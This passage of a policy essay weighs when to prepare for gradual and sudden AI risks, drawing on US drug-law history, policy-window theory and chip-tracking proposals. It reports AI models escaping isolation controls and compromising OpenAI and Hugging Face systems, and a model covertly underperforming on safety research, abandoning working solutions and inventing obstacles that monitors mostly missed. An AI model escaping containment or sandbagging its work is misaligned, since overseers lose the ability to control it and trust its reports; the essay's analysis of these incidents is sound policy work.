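The strong reading depends on premise 2, that no warning will be both clear and early enough to prompt action in time. If people often correct course midway, or even during an emergency, later choices matter much more than the strong reading implies.

### Resistance along the way

Jedlička gives several reasons to expect such corrections. One is that people act on their beliefs about a situation, and their actions can change it. If enough customers believe that a bank will fail, they withdraw their money and cause it to fail. A prediction can also lead people to prevent the predicted outcome. Jedlička uses the term *social singularity* for the point at which people's reactions to an expected AI breakthrough become strong enough to redirect AI development. This could happen before the breakthrough, so V, the date when people recognise the danger, could come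 before most of the harm.

Forecasts can also speed up the decline they predict, as when students stop training for jobs they expect to disappear. Each student can make that choice alone, but resisting the decline usually requires people to organise.

Workers have often managed to resist technology that threatened their jobs. English textile workers broke power looms in 1811 and 1812, and farm labourers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s. American screenwriters went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on the use of AI. Jedlička points out that many of the workers AI threatens are highly skilled, so they may be better placed to organise than earlier workers were. He also expects people whose income depends on AI to defend it. Outcomes could differ greatly between countries with different institutions.

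His examples show that resistance is likely, but they give less reason to expect it to succeed. He says the direct impact of the machine-breaking was often short-lived. He also accepts that a failed revolt can strengthen the existing order for decades, and that past escapes from technological traps may only reflect survivorship bias. Events could follow the gradual scenarios for a long time before unrest suddenly broke out, and by then it might be too late.

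### Whether people keep the means to resist

Kulveit and colleagues answer this kind of optimism by arguing that the slide weakens the means of correction. A strike works because an employer needs the strikers. If human adjusters handle 80 percent of insurance claims in year two, they can stop most of the industry by walking out, but insurers will barely notice a strike in year eight if the adjusters' share has fallen to 5 percent.

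Protest could weaken in a similar way. A government with advanced AI surveillance might predict unrest and break it up before it put pressure on officials. Elections could continue while politicians relied on AI systems to recommend, write and interpret laws. People also can't count on one part of society to correct another. Tobacco companies used their wealth for decades to influence government policy and public attitudes, and AI companies could do the same.

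Jedlička objects that this assumes the security forces would hold back a revolution. But the two accounts are fairly compatible if they describe different periods. People have the most leverage early, when they still do most of the work but have less to complain about. Later they may be angrier but less able to change anything.

The reply therefore supports premise 1 better than premise 2, because it gives a reason to expect that responding will become harder, which makes L longer or U earlier, but no reason to expect a late warning. It also describes a stage that no country has reached. In December 2026 every government still needs human soldiers, police officers and taxpayers, so the ordinary ways of correcting a dangerous technology should work for now.

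### Two American drug laws

US drug law shows how well those ordinary methods can work. By the early 1930s, many critics considered the Food and Drugs Act of 1906 obsolete. A replacement, the Tugwell Bill, reached Congress in 1933 but became deadlocked, according to USP's *1938 Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act (FDCA)*.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had plenty of evidence for reform, but the reform bill still stalled for five years. The agency assembled an exhibition of legal products that a reporter called the "American Chamber of Horrors". FDA's *Part II* recounts that the exhibits included a worthless diabetes cure, an eyelash dye that had blinded a woman and a radium tonic that slowly killed its users.

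In 1937 the S. E. Massengill Company wanted to sell sulfanilamide, a drug effective against streptococcal infections, as a liquid. Its chief chemist dissolved the drug in diethylene glycol, a poisonous chemical used as antifreeze. The law did not require toxicity tests, and the company checked only the mixture's flavour, appearance and fragrance. *Taste of Raspberries, Taste of Death* (Ballentine, 1981) reports that the company sent out 633 shipments of "Elixir Sulfanilamide" starting in early September, and that more than 100 people died, many of them children with sore throats.

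The FDA assigned nearly all of its 239 inspectors and chemists to the search. They recovered over 234 of the 240 gallons, so just under six gallons had caused all the deaths. They could legally seize the product only because the word "elixir" implied that it contained alcohol, and it did not. If the company had called it a "solution", the FDA would have had no authority to seize it.

President Roosevelt signed the new law on 25 June 1938, about eight and a half months after the first reports of deaths reached the American Medical Association. If Congress had started from nothing that October and taken as long as it took over the 1933 bill, the law would have arrived in late 1942. (It would probably have worked faster after a disaster, so this overstates the difference.)

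Something similar happened in 1962. Senator Estes Kefauver had been holding hearings since 1959, but his interest was in high drug prices and misleading advertising, according to FDA's *Kefauver-Harris Amendments Revolutionized Drug Development*. Thalidomide, a sedative that doctors also gave for morning sickness, had caused thousands of babies in other countries to be born with missing or shortened limbs. Embryo Project Encyclopedia's *US Regulatory Response to Thalidomide (1950-2000)* describes how Kefauver alerted the press to the drug's effects that July to revive his bill, which he later said had been losing momentum. Both houses of Congress passed the bill unanimously in October.

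| | 1938 law | 1962 amendments |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the work | Bill introduced in 1933 | Senate hearings from 1959 |
| Early aims | Factory inspections, bans on false claims, and control of cosmetics and medical devices | Truthful labelling and marketing |
| Disaster | Elixir Sulfanilamide | Thalidomide |
| What legislators added afterwards | Proof of safety before a drug goes on sale | Provisions the FDA drafted to prevent another thalidomide |
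| Time from public alarm to law | About eight months | About three months |

Both cases count against the strong reading, because decisions made after a disaster greatly changed what happened next. But neither case came close to a point of no return. The FDA could take a poisonous medicine off the shelves, and no hospital had come to depend on it.

The weaker version of premise 4 fits better, because preparation did more to help Congress act than to give it the right answer. Congress had a bill ready each time, but it did not yet include the most important safety provisions. Legislators added them within months of the disaster. They could do this quickly because they already had a bill to attach them to, sponsors who wanted it passed, and an agency that had spent years studying the old law's faults.

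The 1938 law also served as preparation for thalidomide. It required companies to show that a new drug was safe, so Frances Kelsey, an FDA medical officer, could refuse to approve thalidomide because the evidence was insufficient. The manufacturer had still given the drug to more than 1,200 doctors for trials, and the FDA linked it to 17 births of deformed infants in the United States, compared with thousands in other countries. Kelsey's refusal did far more for the children at risk from thalidomide than any law passed in October 1962 could have, but the 1938 law that allowed her to refuse was itself a response to an earlier disaster.

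### How policy windows open and close

The political scientist John Kingdon's 1984 theory helps explain both cases. As Signé (2026) summarises it in *From agenda setting to policy adoption*, three things usually develop separately: people come to see something as a problem, experts work out possible solutions, and the political mood changes. A government is most likely to adopt a policy when all three come together during a brief *policy window*.

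In 1937, the solution had already been available for four years. The elixir made the problem impossible to ignore, and the public outcry changed the politics. In 1962, Kefauver acted as what Kingdon calls a policy entrepreneur, someone who looks for an opportunity to attach a solution to a problem. He already had a bill, which gave him a good reason to make sure the press heard about thalidomide.

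Thomas Birkland found that whether a disaster opens a window for change depends on several conditions. Those Signé lists include existing public concern about the subject, clear causes and harms, and organised groups ready to press for change. In the 1930s, for example, women's groups had already been campaigning for consumer protection, according to FDLI's *Commemorating the 80th anniversary*.

Attention to a problem also doesn't guarantee a decision. Later versions of Kingdon's theory include two windows, one in which a problem reaches the agenda and another in which legislators make the decision. Leaders may promise action in the first and fail to win a majority in the second. An insurance scandal in year eight might lead to a promise to restore human adjusters, followed by two years of argument over who should pay them.

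Maricopa Community Colleges' *Policy Streams and “Windows” of Opportunity* quotes Kingdon as writing that if people miss a window, "they must bide their time until the next opportunity comes along". The wait can be long, since the major drug laws of 1906, 1938 and 1962 came 32 and 24 years apart. Three dates are far too few to estimate a rate, but if such windows opened at random once every 28 years on average, the chance of one opening in a given decade would be about 30 percent.

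These cases may also make crises look more useful than they are. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* (2007) reports that scholars commonly say new regulation follows crises, tragedies or scandals. But people pay more attention to disasters that led to laws than to those that led to nothing. Because the 1933 bill might eventually have passed anyway, nobody can say exactly how much difference the elixir disaster made.

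### Why a slow failure may have no such event

The elixir killed over 100 people in about two months. Walter Campbell, who ran the FDA in 1937, pointed to other drugs that had harmed people more slowly. Dinitrophenol had been causing deaths and blindness for years, and cinchophen had killed people by damaging their livers. The harm from these drugs had not been enough to get the bill through Congress.

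The deaths were also unusually easy to trace. The victims had all taken the same raspberry-flavoured medicine from the same company and died with similar symptoms of kidney failure. One inspector recognised an unreported victim from the symptoms alone. In the insurance example, patients die from illnesses they already had, in different hospitals, over eight years. A doctor can compare death rates and show that refused claims raised them, but she often cannot say which patients would otherwise have lived.

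A slow harm can still create an opportunity for policy change. The best example is thalidomide, whose harm built up over years. *Policy Tragedy and the Emergence of Regulation* classes it as a slowly materialising epidemic, in contrast to an instantaneous disaster such as the Bhopal gas leak. But the injuries were rare and recognisable, and governments could remove their single cause by withdrawing one drug.

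A loss of influence is even harder to turn into an event, because it causes no distinctive injury and may have no identifiable victim. Citizens whose views no longer affect legislation might be richer and healthier than before. Kulveit and colleagues' proposed measures of human influence could help if a statistics office published them every year. News that AI systems had, for the first time, made most major company decisions might attract some attention, though probably much less than photographs of injured children did. Any threshold a government chose for raising the alarm would also be somewhat arbitrary.

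A slow failure could also create an opportunity for the wrong remedy. If the public learned that one insurer's system had denied treatment to hundreds of children, legislators might ban that system but do nothing about the complaint counts or the closed adjuster courses. Premise 2 therefore seems too strong as a claim about all warnings, though it is more plausible for warnings that identify the underlying problem.

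### Signs of correction in 2026

Several events in 2026 show how quickly people can respond to an acute AI incident. During internal tests of hacking ability with reduced safeguards, OpenAI's models escaped the controls meant to isolate them. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. In August, OpenAI slowed some of its training and promised stronger security and monitoring. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cited the incident and early evidence that a forthcoming model might reach the company's "Critical" threshold for hacking ability.

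In September a research model gained limited internet access, and OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models from 20 September to 1 October. Kahn (2026) reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* that the upgrades made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient.

OpenAI then made larger changes. During the pause, its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally, this documentation would become a *safety case*, a detailed, evidence-based argument about risk, as used in aviation and nuclear power. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes training without live internet access and a central system that can stop a model's output within 35 seconds of a halt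 order. OpenAI also brought in four outside organisations, including Apollo Research and METR, to assess its models and safeguards, according to its *Our first phase of embedded assessments*.

This is decent evidence against premise 2 for acute incidents, because the warnings were clear and the company stopped within days. It also fits the weak reading, since OpenAI could borrow the idea of a safety case from other industries and halt training on its own computers. But it took a second escape to show that the first repairs were inadequate.

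None of these measures does much about a gradual loss of influence. A 35-second halt is useful when a model is breaking into another company's network, but much less so when hospitals can't work without a claims system that has been refusing treatment for eight years. Outside assessors could check whether such a system followed its instructions, but it might do so and still contribute to the loss of influence.

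The US government responded with powers it already had. In October 2026 the Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives.

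The commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices without waiting for an AI law, which saves years. It might be able to act against an insurer that lied to customers about how its system decided claims. Its powers are poorly suited to a loss of influence that results from honest companies selling products people want. The documents could still help, because officials may learn things from them about AI companies that nobody would have volunteered.

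Public opinion has also moved towards caution. In AP-NORC's *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (2026), 64 percent of US adults, including majorities of both parties, thought AI was developing too fast, and only 8 percent thought too slowly. This could supply the political part of a policy window. But people may want AI to slow down because they fear for their jobs, dislike fake videos or expect a catastrophe, and each group would support different laws.

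The reason they give may matter a great deal. In research that Signé discusses, Schiff (2024) found that social media discussion of AI's economic effects influenced what US legislators paid attention to, but discussion of its ethics did not. Job losses might therefore get a response when a less tangible loss of control would not. But if that response were only payments to unemployed workers, it would leave them more dependent on the state, as Kulveit and colleagues warn.

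AI companies are preparing their own solutions. OpenAI's October proposals covered cybersecurity, and the company promised more on pacing AI development. It may well be right about both. But Khanal and colleagues (2025), whom Signé also cites, describe large technology companies as "super policy entrepreneurs" that can influence which problems governments notice, which solutions they consider and which politicians support them. Who writes these proposals matters because, if a crisis suddenly gives legislators a chance to act, they will probably use a text that already exists.

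### Choices spread over decades

Premise 2 is much weaker if people will have many chances to respond. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that they will. They expect AI to transform society over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners got little benefit from replacing a steam engine with an electric motor until they redesigned their buildings and working methods around it. Electric power took nearly 40 years to have much visible effect on productivity.

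They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it and adopting those products. Adoption is slow because organisations have to change their habits, staff and rules, and it is especially slow where mistakes can kill people. Rapid improvement in AI models therefore doesn't refute the argument by itself. They also think that counts of users can mislead. A survey found that 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but this amounted to only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours. (The survey is now more than two years old, and use has grown a great deal.)

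In a September 2025 guide to the essay, Narayanan and Kapoor added that a long chain of events connects new AI abilities to their effects on society. People can intervene at many points along it, particularly when organisations deploy AI. The insurance regulator could approve automated decisions for broken arms in year one, study the results, and postpone any decision about cancer treatment. If the first insurer made serious mistakes, she might learn about them before the other insurers bought the same system.

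Narayanan and Kapoor think resilience should be the main aim of policy. They want governments to strengthen society's ability to limit harm and recover from it, for example by funding independent research, building technical expertise and protecting institutions such as a free press. They oppose concentrating AI in a few hands for the sake of safety, partly because doing so creates single points of failure.

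Their view contradicts the strong reading but not the weak one, since people have to build most forms of resilience before they need them. The disagreement is mainly about what to prepare. Someone who expects adoption to take decades can rely more on experience and less on early restrictions that may be mistaken.

People may not use extra time well. It may be sensible for a college to close its course for claims adjusters, for a hospital to dismiss its billing staff, and for an insurer to remove its appeals desk, but nobody decides whether the country should lose the ability to process claims by hand. If these choices were spread over 30 years, they would be easier to study, but people would also be more likely to overlook them.

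Narayanan and Kapoor expect businesses to want AI systems that people can control, because uncontrolled systems make expensive mistakes, and they think more human jobs will consist of controlling AI. This responds directly to the fear that people will become unnecessary, but the argument is weaker when someone else pays for the mistake. An insurer, for example, has much less reason to control a system that underpays claims than one that overpays them.

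### Who acts once prevention fails

Resilience also requires organisations to act together, and Mengesha's *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* argues that this ability is largely missing. AI companies have focused mostly on preventing accidents, through tests, limits on use and rules for withholding dangerous models. They are much less prepared to respond when those measures fail, especially when a failure spreads from one company or sector to another.

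Even very good prevention eventually fails if it is tested enough times. If safeguards stop 99 percent of serious failures and 100 independent ones arise, the chance that at least one gets through is about 63 percent. Mengesha still thinks prevention deserves the most investment overall, but argues that the next dollar may do more good if spent on a coordinated response.

Experiments on climate cooperation suggest why companies and governments may not coordinate without help. In these experiments, players pay into a common fund to keep the group from crossing a catastrophic threshold. When they do not know where the threshold is, contributions collapse, even among players who would prefer to cooperate. According to Mengesha, each player becomes less confident that the others will pay, so paying alone looks pointless. The thresholds in a slow AI failure are at least as uncertain.

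Other fields agree on emergency procedures in advance. The International Health Regulations require countries to report certain disease outbreaks within set times, and nuclear authorities share a scale for classifying accidents. Officials therefore don't have to decide what counts as an emergency while one is happening. But these systems developed over decades, often after disasters, and there may not be as much time to learn from experience with AI.

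Mengesha proposes a *Scenario Response Registry*. A public authority would publish a set of crisis scenarios, and AI laboratories, cloud companies, infrastructure operators and government agencies would each file an "if-then" plan. The plan would state what would trigger a response, what the organisation would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would then check the plans for gaps and conflicts and test them in exercises.

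Conflicts between backup plans are easy to overlook. Suppose three hospital groups each plan to hire 500 retired adjusters if the automated claims systems fail, but the region has only 600 of them. Each plan looks adequate on its own, but together they are 900 people short. A registry of these plans could reveal the shortage in year four, when colleges would still have time to train more adjusters.

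Filing commitments in advance could also make a joint shutdown easier. An insurer that fears losing its customers may refuse to switch off its system first, but agree if every other insurer files the same commitment. Mengesha suggests that organisations post bonds, which they would lose if they did not act when their trigger was met. The authority would need a way to verify compliance, and organisations might file impressive plans that they have neither the ability nor the intention to carry out. Voters also tend to neglect preparedness, so the authority could struggle to get money for exercises.

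Mengesha thinks a registry could begin without a global agreement. One country, or a few willing companies, could start with some scenarios, a body to review the plans and regular exercises, as long as others could join later using compatible procedures. This would be much less useful against a rival that stayed outside and kept expanding, but it would at least reduce confusion among participants.

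The registry suits sudden incidents best, because a stolen model or a cyberattack gives people an obvious moment to open their plans. For a slow failure, someone would have to choose a statistic as the trigger. The insurance regulator might require action when fewer than 40 percent of hospitals could process claims for a month without AI. She would have to test the hospitals regularly, since they might overstate this ability to avoid paying to restore it. If the share fell to 39 percent in year six, the insurers would have to start hiring adjusters then, two years before the doctor published her report.

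## What early preparation should come first

Testing hospitals, training adjusters, inspecting claims software and bargaining with insurers would all help the insurance regulator, but she may have only a dozen staff in the first year. Even if she follows the advice to start early, she still has to choose which of these to do first. Some of the work may be better left until she knows more about how the systems fail, or has better tools for studying them.

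### Why direct work can often wait

In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked how the value of an hour's work depends on when someone does it. His main reason for waiting is that people see distant threats poorly. A researcher might spend ten years making self-improving AI safer and then learn that the danger came from something else, that mainstream AI researchers would have done the work anyway, or that policy mattered more. Ord thought it quite plausible that specific research done in 2014 was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later, partly because later researchers would have better tools.

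Other kinds of work are more useful if people do them early. A group heading in the wrong direction gains more by changing course in its second year than in its twentieth. Skills, political influence and a well-run organisation stay useful for as long as they last. Ord guessed that an hour of early recruiting could produce a hundred hours of work later, though he warned that a movement that grows too fast may change its values or collapse. Some research also has to happen in sequence, so adding people at the end doesn't speed it up much. He was least sure how much sequence matters, because the business examples he knew suggested a head start of a couple of years at most.

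He concluded that people should put more of the following decade's effort into choosing a direction and building general capacity, and leave more of the research on specific risks for later. He made exceptions for early research that shows whether a risk is credible or gives a young field academic standing. For the insurance regulator, the same reasoning favours collecting records and hiring good staff before writing detailed rules for cancer claims.

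The decade covered by Ord's 2014 argument ended in 2024. He expected most of the risk from AI to be 25 to 35 years away, based on a survey whose median date for roughly human-level AI was 2040, or 2050 among leading researchers. *Broad Timelines* (2026) gives Ord's own median as 2038 for AI that is doubling the rate of scientific progress and could take over the world if it were misaligned. That is twelve years away, which leaves much less time to wait for a clearer view of the problem. Researchers also have a clearer view now, since they can look for reward-seeking in real models instead of guessing how future ones might behave. Ord's argument therefore supports more direct work today than it did in 2014.

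### What people can leave to later AI systems

Someone could extend the case for waiting and leave most of the direct work to AI, based on Carl Shulman's and Rohin Shah's view that people would use AI to improve alignment and human reasoning. If they are right, a year of alignment research by humans in 2026 may save only a few days of research by AI in 2030.

In a comment under *What failure looks like*, SoerenMind wrote that this would take one system somewhat smarter than people and somewhat aligned. It would help them build a better system, which would help with the next, and so on. SoerenMind called this plausible but a big assumption. If each system has a 95 percent chance of producing a well-aligned successor, for example, the chance of ten successes in a row is only about 60 percent. People could improve those odds by checking each system, but they would need checks that work on systems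 smarter than themselves.

OpenAI's *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) reports that the company's GPT-6 Astra model did worse work on some safety research without disclosing it. On matched coding tasks, the model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when OpenAI framed the work as safety research, and about 16 percent when the framing was research on making AI more capable. Staff had also seen the model abandon working solutions and invent obstacles, and OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the behaviour.

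If a company gave both capability and safety research to a model like this, it would get 1.6 times as much finished capability work as safety work for the same effort. Delegation could then widen the gap between what AI can do and how well people can control it, even though the model was doing some useful safety work. The concealment is probably worse than the lost output, because when a safety method fails in a trial, researchers need to know whether the method was bad or the model wasn't trying.

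This doesn't rule out delegation. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, showed essentially no gap. Astra's drop was associated with ethical doubts, and OpenAI thinks an open refusal would arguably have been right for many of the tasks, such as teaching models to evade monitors. Other laboratories can also use the same test, which gives a model matched work under two descriptions. But the gap grew during reinforcement learning, and OpenAI didn't find the exact cause. Before people hand over the research, they therefore need good tests of whether an AI system is really trying, and they can't leave those tests to the systems they are unsure about.

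Even perfectly honest AI systems might arrive too late for some problems. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse consider a period when AI speeds up technological progress so much that people face one hard-to-reverse decision after another. The problems they discuss include new weapons of mass destruction, autocracies that rely on AI, and races to claim resources in space. They think people can leave some of these problems to aligned superintelligence, but not those that arise before it exists or that people can solve only within a limited time.

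A window for preparation can close because early decisions set precedents or because a remedy takes a long time to work. It can also close because people learn who is going to win. In year one, ten insurers of similar size might all accept a rule that no claims system may handle more than 30 percent of the market, since none knows whose system will do best. By year eight, the insurer whose system handles 60 percent would fight the same rule.

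In the insurance example, an AI system in year eight could probably write an excellent audit manual in an afternoon, but it couldn't supply missing records or turn students into experienced adjusters by the end of the month. The regulator therefore needs to start on the records and the training early and can leave the manual for later.

Preparation can also affect who gets help from AI, and how much. If only the insurers can afford the best systems in year eight, their methods for evading audits will be better than the regulator's manual for conducting them. She could prepare by arranging secure access to good systems for her staff, though she would still have to test whether the systems were working as well as they could.

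### How much of the early period is left

By December 2026, more than a billion people were using AI. In October, CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026) reported that large technology companies were releasing new digital assistants almost daily. Fortune reported in December that OpenAI's assistants, called Dots, can browse the web, send email and make purchases through any accounts the user connects.

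AI writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but Daniel Kokotajlo told Lawfare in August that these companies hadn't yet fully automated AI research. If they do, AI could improve much faster, and people would have less time for every other kind of preparation.

Sebastian Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026) put the best model that anyone can download about three months behind the best closed models available to the public. If a new public model turns out to be dangerous and the gap stays the same, governments have about three months before people can download something similar. Even the EU's quick ban on sexual deepfakes took 13 months to apply. Officials would get an earlier warning if companies had to report on the stronger models they haven't released.

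These facts show that people are adopting AI quickly, but not that they depend on it. Most people with a digital assistant could manage without it next week, with some annoyance. It is probably too late to decide whether companies should sell these assistants, but there is still time to decide what records the assistants must keep, or how many hospitals must be able to work without automated claims.

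### Four tests for a task

The arguments about timing suggest four questions to ask about any task:

- Would delay make it impossible or much more expensive?
- How long does it take to produce a benefit?
- Could people with more experience, or better AI systems, do it just as well later?
- Does anyone know enough to do it well now?

A task should come early if it takes years, if nobody could do it later, and if people know how to begin. They can begin with less knowledge when mistakes are easy to correct, as the legislators' choice between two rules showed.

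The table applies these tests to Barnett's five recommendations for keeping the option of restraining AI, and to three other tasks.

| Task | Does delay close it off? | Lead time | Could someone do it later? | Is enough known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Track AI chips | Yes, as chips spread | Years, since trackers go into new chips | No | Mostly |
| Keep chip production concentrated | Slowly | Short for export controls | Partly | Partly, since controls can backfire |
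| Develop ways to monitor chips | Partly | A year or two, perhaps more | Partly | Enough for prototypes |
| Track AI capabilities | Yes, if a dangerous model appears unnoticed | Months for reports, years for skilled inspectors | No | Enough for reports, but not for precise limits |
| Diplomacy with rivals | A war could close it | Years | No | Partly, from arms control |
| Measure human influence | Yes, for early data | Years | Only the analysis | Enough for rough measures |
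| Research on proxy objectives | Yes, where competition is spreading a flawed system | Unknown | Much of it, if AI systems really try | Partly |
| Detailed rules for future systems | Rarely | One to seven years | Mostly | No |

Chip tracking shows how much a delay can matter. Barnett wants governments to find existing stockpiles and to require new chips to prove where they are in order to work. If the world's AI computing power doubles every year and a tracking rule covers only new chips, starting the rule in two years would leave four times as much computing power untracked as starting it today. Investigators might trace 98.5 percent of it in either case, but the remaining 1.5 percent would still be four times as large after the delay. That difference matters because a hidden AI project needs a certain amount of computing power rather than a certain share.

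Barnett also proposes limiting direct sales of chips to small buyers and offering them access over the internet instead. This would keep chips in a few large data centres that inspectors can find, while still letting small companies use them. It would also make more businesses dependent on the same few suppliers, which is a drawback for someone who fears lock-in but doesn't matter much to someone who mainly fears a dangerous new model.

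Monitoring inside the data centres is less advanced. Governments would need equipment that could distinguish training a new model from using an existing one, and that a hostile state couldn't fool. Barnett expects that without it, governments might have to switch the chips off and let rivals' inspectors confirm they were off, which would also end the benefits of safe AI. Harack (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, finds that near-term research and government policy could make later agreements more likely by reducing their cost and the security worries they raise. He is less hopeful about detailed rules for AI in mobile devices such as weapons, where the political obstacles are severe.

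To track capabilities, Barnett would require AI companies to report what their models can do, any incidents, and how many chips they hold. He would also protect whistleblowers, and he suggests that governments could go further and station permanent inspectors at AI companies, as the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission does at power plants. Officials don't yet know how to turn test results into a precise risk level, but they can still collect the results. Tracking capabilities requires less prior knowledge than a ban does, because a report that proves useless does little harm.

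Diplomacy could begin equally modestly, with the United States and China telling each other where their main AI data centres are and how capable their unreleased models have become. Barnett thinks this would build some of the trust that a larger agreement needs and help each side judge when the other was close to building a dangerous model.

Barnett says these measures would impose relatively small burdens today, and that governments could use nearly the same tools to slow, steer or stop AI. But all five mainly address dangerous new models, so they do little for the patients in the insurance example.

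Measuring human influence does more for those patients. If a statistics office asks this year how much AI assistants spend without supervision, the figure will be small, but it will be the baseline for every later survey. Nobody can collect this year's figure in 2032, however good AI has become at statistics. The early questions may be badly chosen, but the office can add better ones and keep the old answers.

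Two parts of the research on proxy objectives should come first. One is testing whether AI systems really try when they do safety research, because any later delegation depends on it. The other is fixing rewards in systems that companies are already rushing to copy. Much of the theory could wait for better tools. In the insurance example, the first claims system's reward needs fixing in year one, but a general theory of how to measure health can come later.

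Detailed rules for systems that don't exist yet are the worst candidate for early preparation, because legislators would have to guess at how the systems work, which later legislators will know. Legislators can still build the capacity to make such rules, as Winter and Bullock recommend.

### If two years are left, or fifteen

The right order also depends on how soon people will lose most of their ability to change the outcome. If they lose it within two years, the cause would probably have to be a sudden jump in AI ability, because hospitals, courts and armies can't come to depend completely on AI that fast. A slow failure is much more plausible if the loss takes fifteen years.

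The table ranks the same eight tasks for each case, with 1 as the most urgent. The ranks are judgements, and someone could reasonably swap neighbouring ones.

| Task | Rank with two years left | Rank with fifteen years left | Main reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Track AI capabilities | 1 | 2 | Useful in both cases |
| Diplomacy with rivals | 2 | 3 | A rushed stopgap in one case, a lasting treaty in the other |
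| Track AI chips | 3 | 7 | Today's chips will be obsolete in fifteen years |
| Develop ways to monitor chips | 4 | 5 | Barely ready in time if only two years are left |
| Research on proxy objectives | 5 | 4 | Two years allows little beyond testing AI research assistants |
| Keep chip production concentrated | 6 | 6 | It will last two years anyway, and controls may backfire over fifteen |
| Measure human influence | 7 | 1 | Two surveys show little, but fifteen show a trend |
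| Detailed rules for future systems | 8 | 8 | Too slow in one case, too early in the other |

Barnett considers the concentration of chip production more important than its rank here suggests. But he notes that new ways of making chips have taken decades to mature, so governments don't have to do much to preserve that concentration for two years. Ord warns that over a longer period, export controls may give China the incentive and the time to build a strong chip industry of its own. A policy that works well over two years could therefore do harm over a longer period.

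Training people, by contrast, pays off slowly. Suppose a government has ten good AI inspectors, and each can train one more every three years. After fifteen years it has 320. After two years it still has ten, and they have spent some of their inspection time teaching. Ord gives AI governance itself as a real example of slow growth. When the researcher Allan Dafoe described the field to him about ten years ago, Ord didn't know what the term meant. Hundreds of people now work in it, and many governments want to hire them.

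Nobody knows which case applies. Ord's 80 percent range for transformative AI is 3 to 100 years. He told Wiblin in July 2026 that general AI could easily be more than a decade away, but he didn't rule out an *intelligence explosion*, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones.

Even people who expect AI to advance quickly are very uncertain. According to Ord, Kokotajlo's forecast gives a 28 percent chance that AI will match top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks during the current US presidential term, which ends in January 2029. It gives 35 percent for the next term, 13 percent for the one after, and 24 percent for all later dates. Suppose a slow project is worth 10 if AI reaches that level after January 2033 and nothing otherwise, while a quick project is worth 3 whatever happens. On Kokotajlo's numbers the slow project is worth 3.7 on average, so it beats the quick one even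 for someone with his expectations. (The example assumes that the arrival of such AI would end the project's usefulness, which may be too strict.)

Governments can prepare for more than one possible arrival date for advanced AI. Ord recommends that they prepare more for an early arrival than its probability alone would justify, because the world is least ready for it. He suspects that people who already work on AI risk focus on early arrival enough, or too much. He also advises against plans that depend heavily on today's politicians, companies and technology, which is another reason to put off detailed rules.

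Tracking capabilities and diplomacy rank near the top in both cases, so governments can start on them before agreeing on dates. Measuring human influence looks like a waste if only two years are left, but adding a few questions to a business survey is cheap enough to be worth the risk. A large reserve of claims adjusters is harder to justify until it is clearer how long it will be needed.

### What advocates propose

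The most detailed proposal from advocates is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026), by Thomas Larsen, Daniel Kokotajlo and four others. It describes a future in which the United States and China make a deal in 2029 and delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. All research on improving AI becomes public, and dozens of companies around the world catch up with the leaders. If the deal breaks down, each side can destroy the computing power that the other built under the deal. *AI 2040* presents this as a recommendation rather than a prediction, and in its story the plan works "only in the nick of time".

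Much of Plan A depends on work done beforehand. Its scenario includes an early crash programme for verification technology, added during drafting when it became clear that a robust agreement would need this technology and that most of it didn't exist. Scott Alexander's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) estimates that the technology would take one or two years to prepare. Governments could easily fit that in before 2029 if they began now, but would find it very hard if they waited until the negotiations. Larsen's *Plan A: Suggestions For Further Work* calls for equipment that would limit existing chips to running models, and for reforms that make it easier for the US government to hire technical experts.

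A deal could also start with less. *Total research transparency would be nice* describes how governments might quickly set up a crude stopgap and build it into a mature system. The stopgap is a useful target for anyone who thinks only two years may be left, but even a crude deal needs a list of data centres and inspectors who know what to look for.

Kokotajlo partly regrets the order of events in the scenario. He told Lawfare that almost nothing important happens in it until the deal with China, and that serious domestic regulation should probably come first. He thinks domestic regulation would be easier to pass, and that China would be more likely to agree to a deal if the United States had already started applying a good version of the rules at home. The four tests also support starting with domestic regulation, because reporting by American companies needs no foreign consent and would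 produce information that negotiators could use.

According to Timewell, the AI Futures Project gives Plan A only a 3 to 15 percent chance of happening, and racing ahead at full speed a 25 to 50 percent chance. A reader of the group's announcement objected that the plan assumes politicians will come to see AI as a race with China towards superintelligence, and ignores the chance that the US government takes over the AI companies. There are some signs of political interest. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported that Vice President JD Vance had read the group's earlier scenario, *AI 2027*. Kokotajlo was also encouraged by a petition in which about 1,000 employees of AI companies asked for governments to have the power to slow AI development. He said OpenAI and Anthropic had more or less endorsed it. With odds this low, it makes sense to start with preparation that would still be useful if Plan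 A failed. Chip tracking and better experts in government would help with almost any plan, including one to race ahead more carefully.

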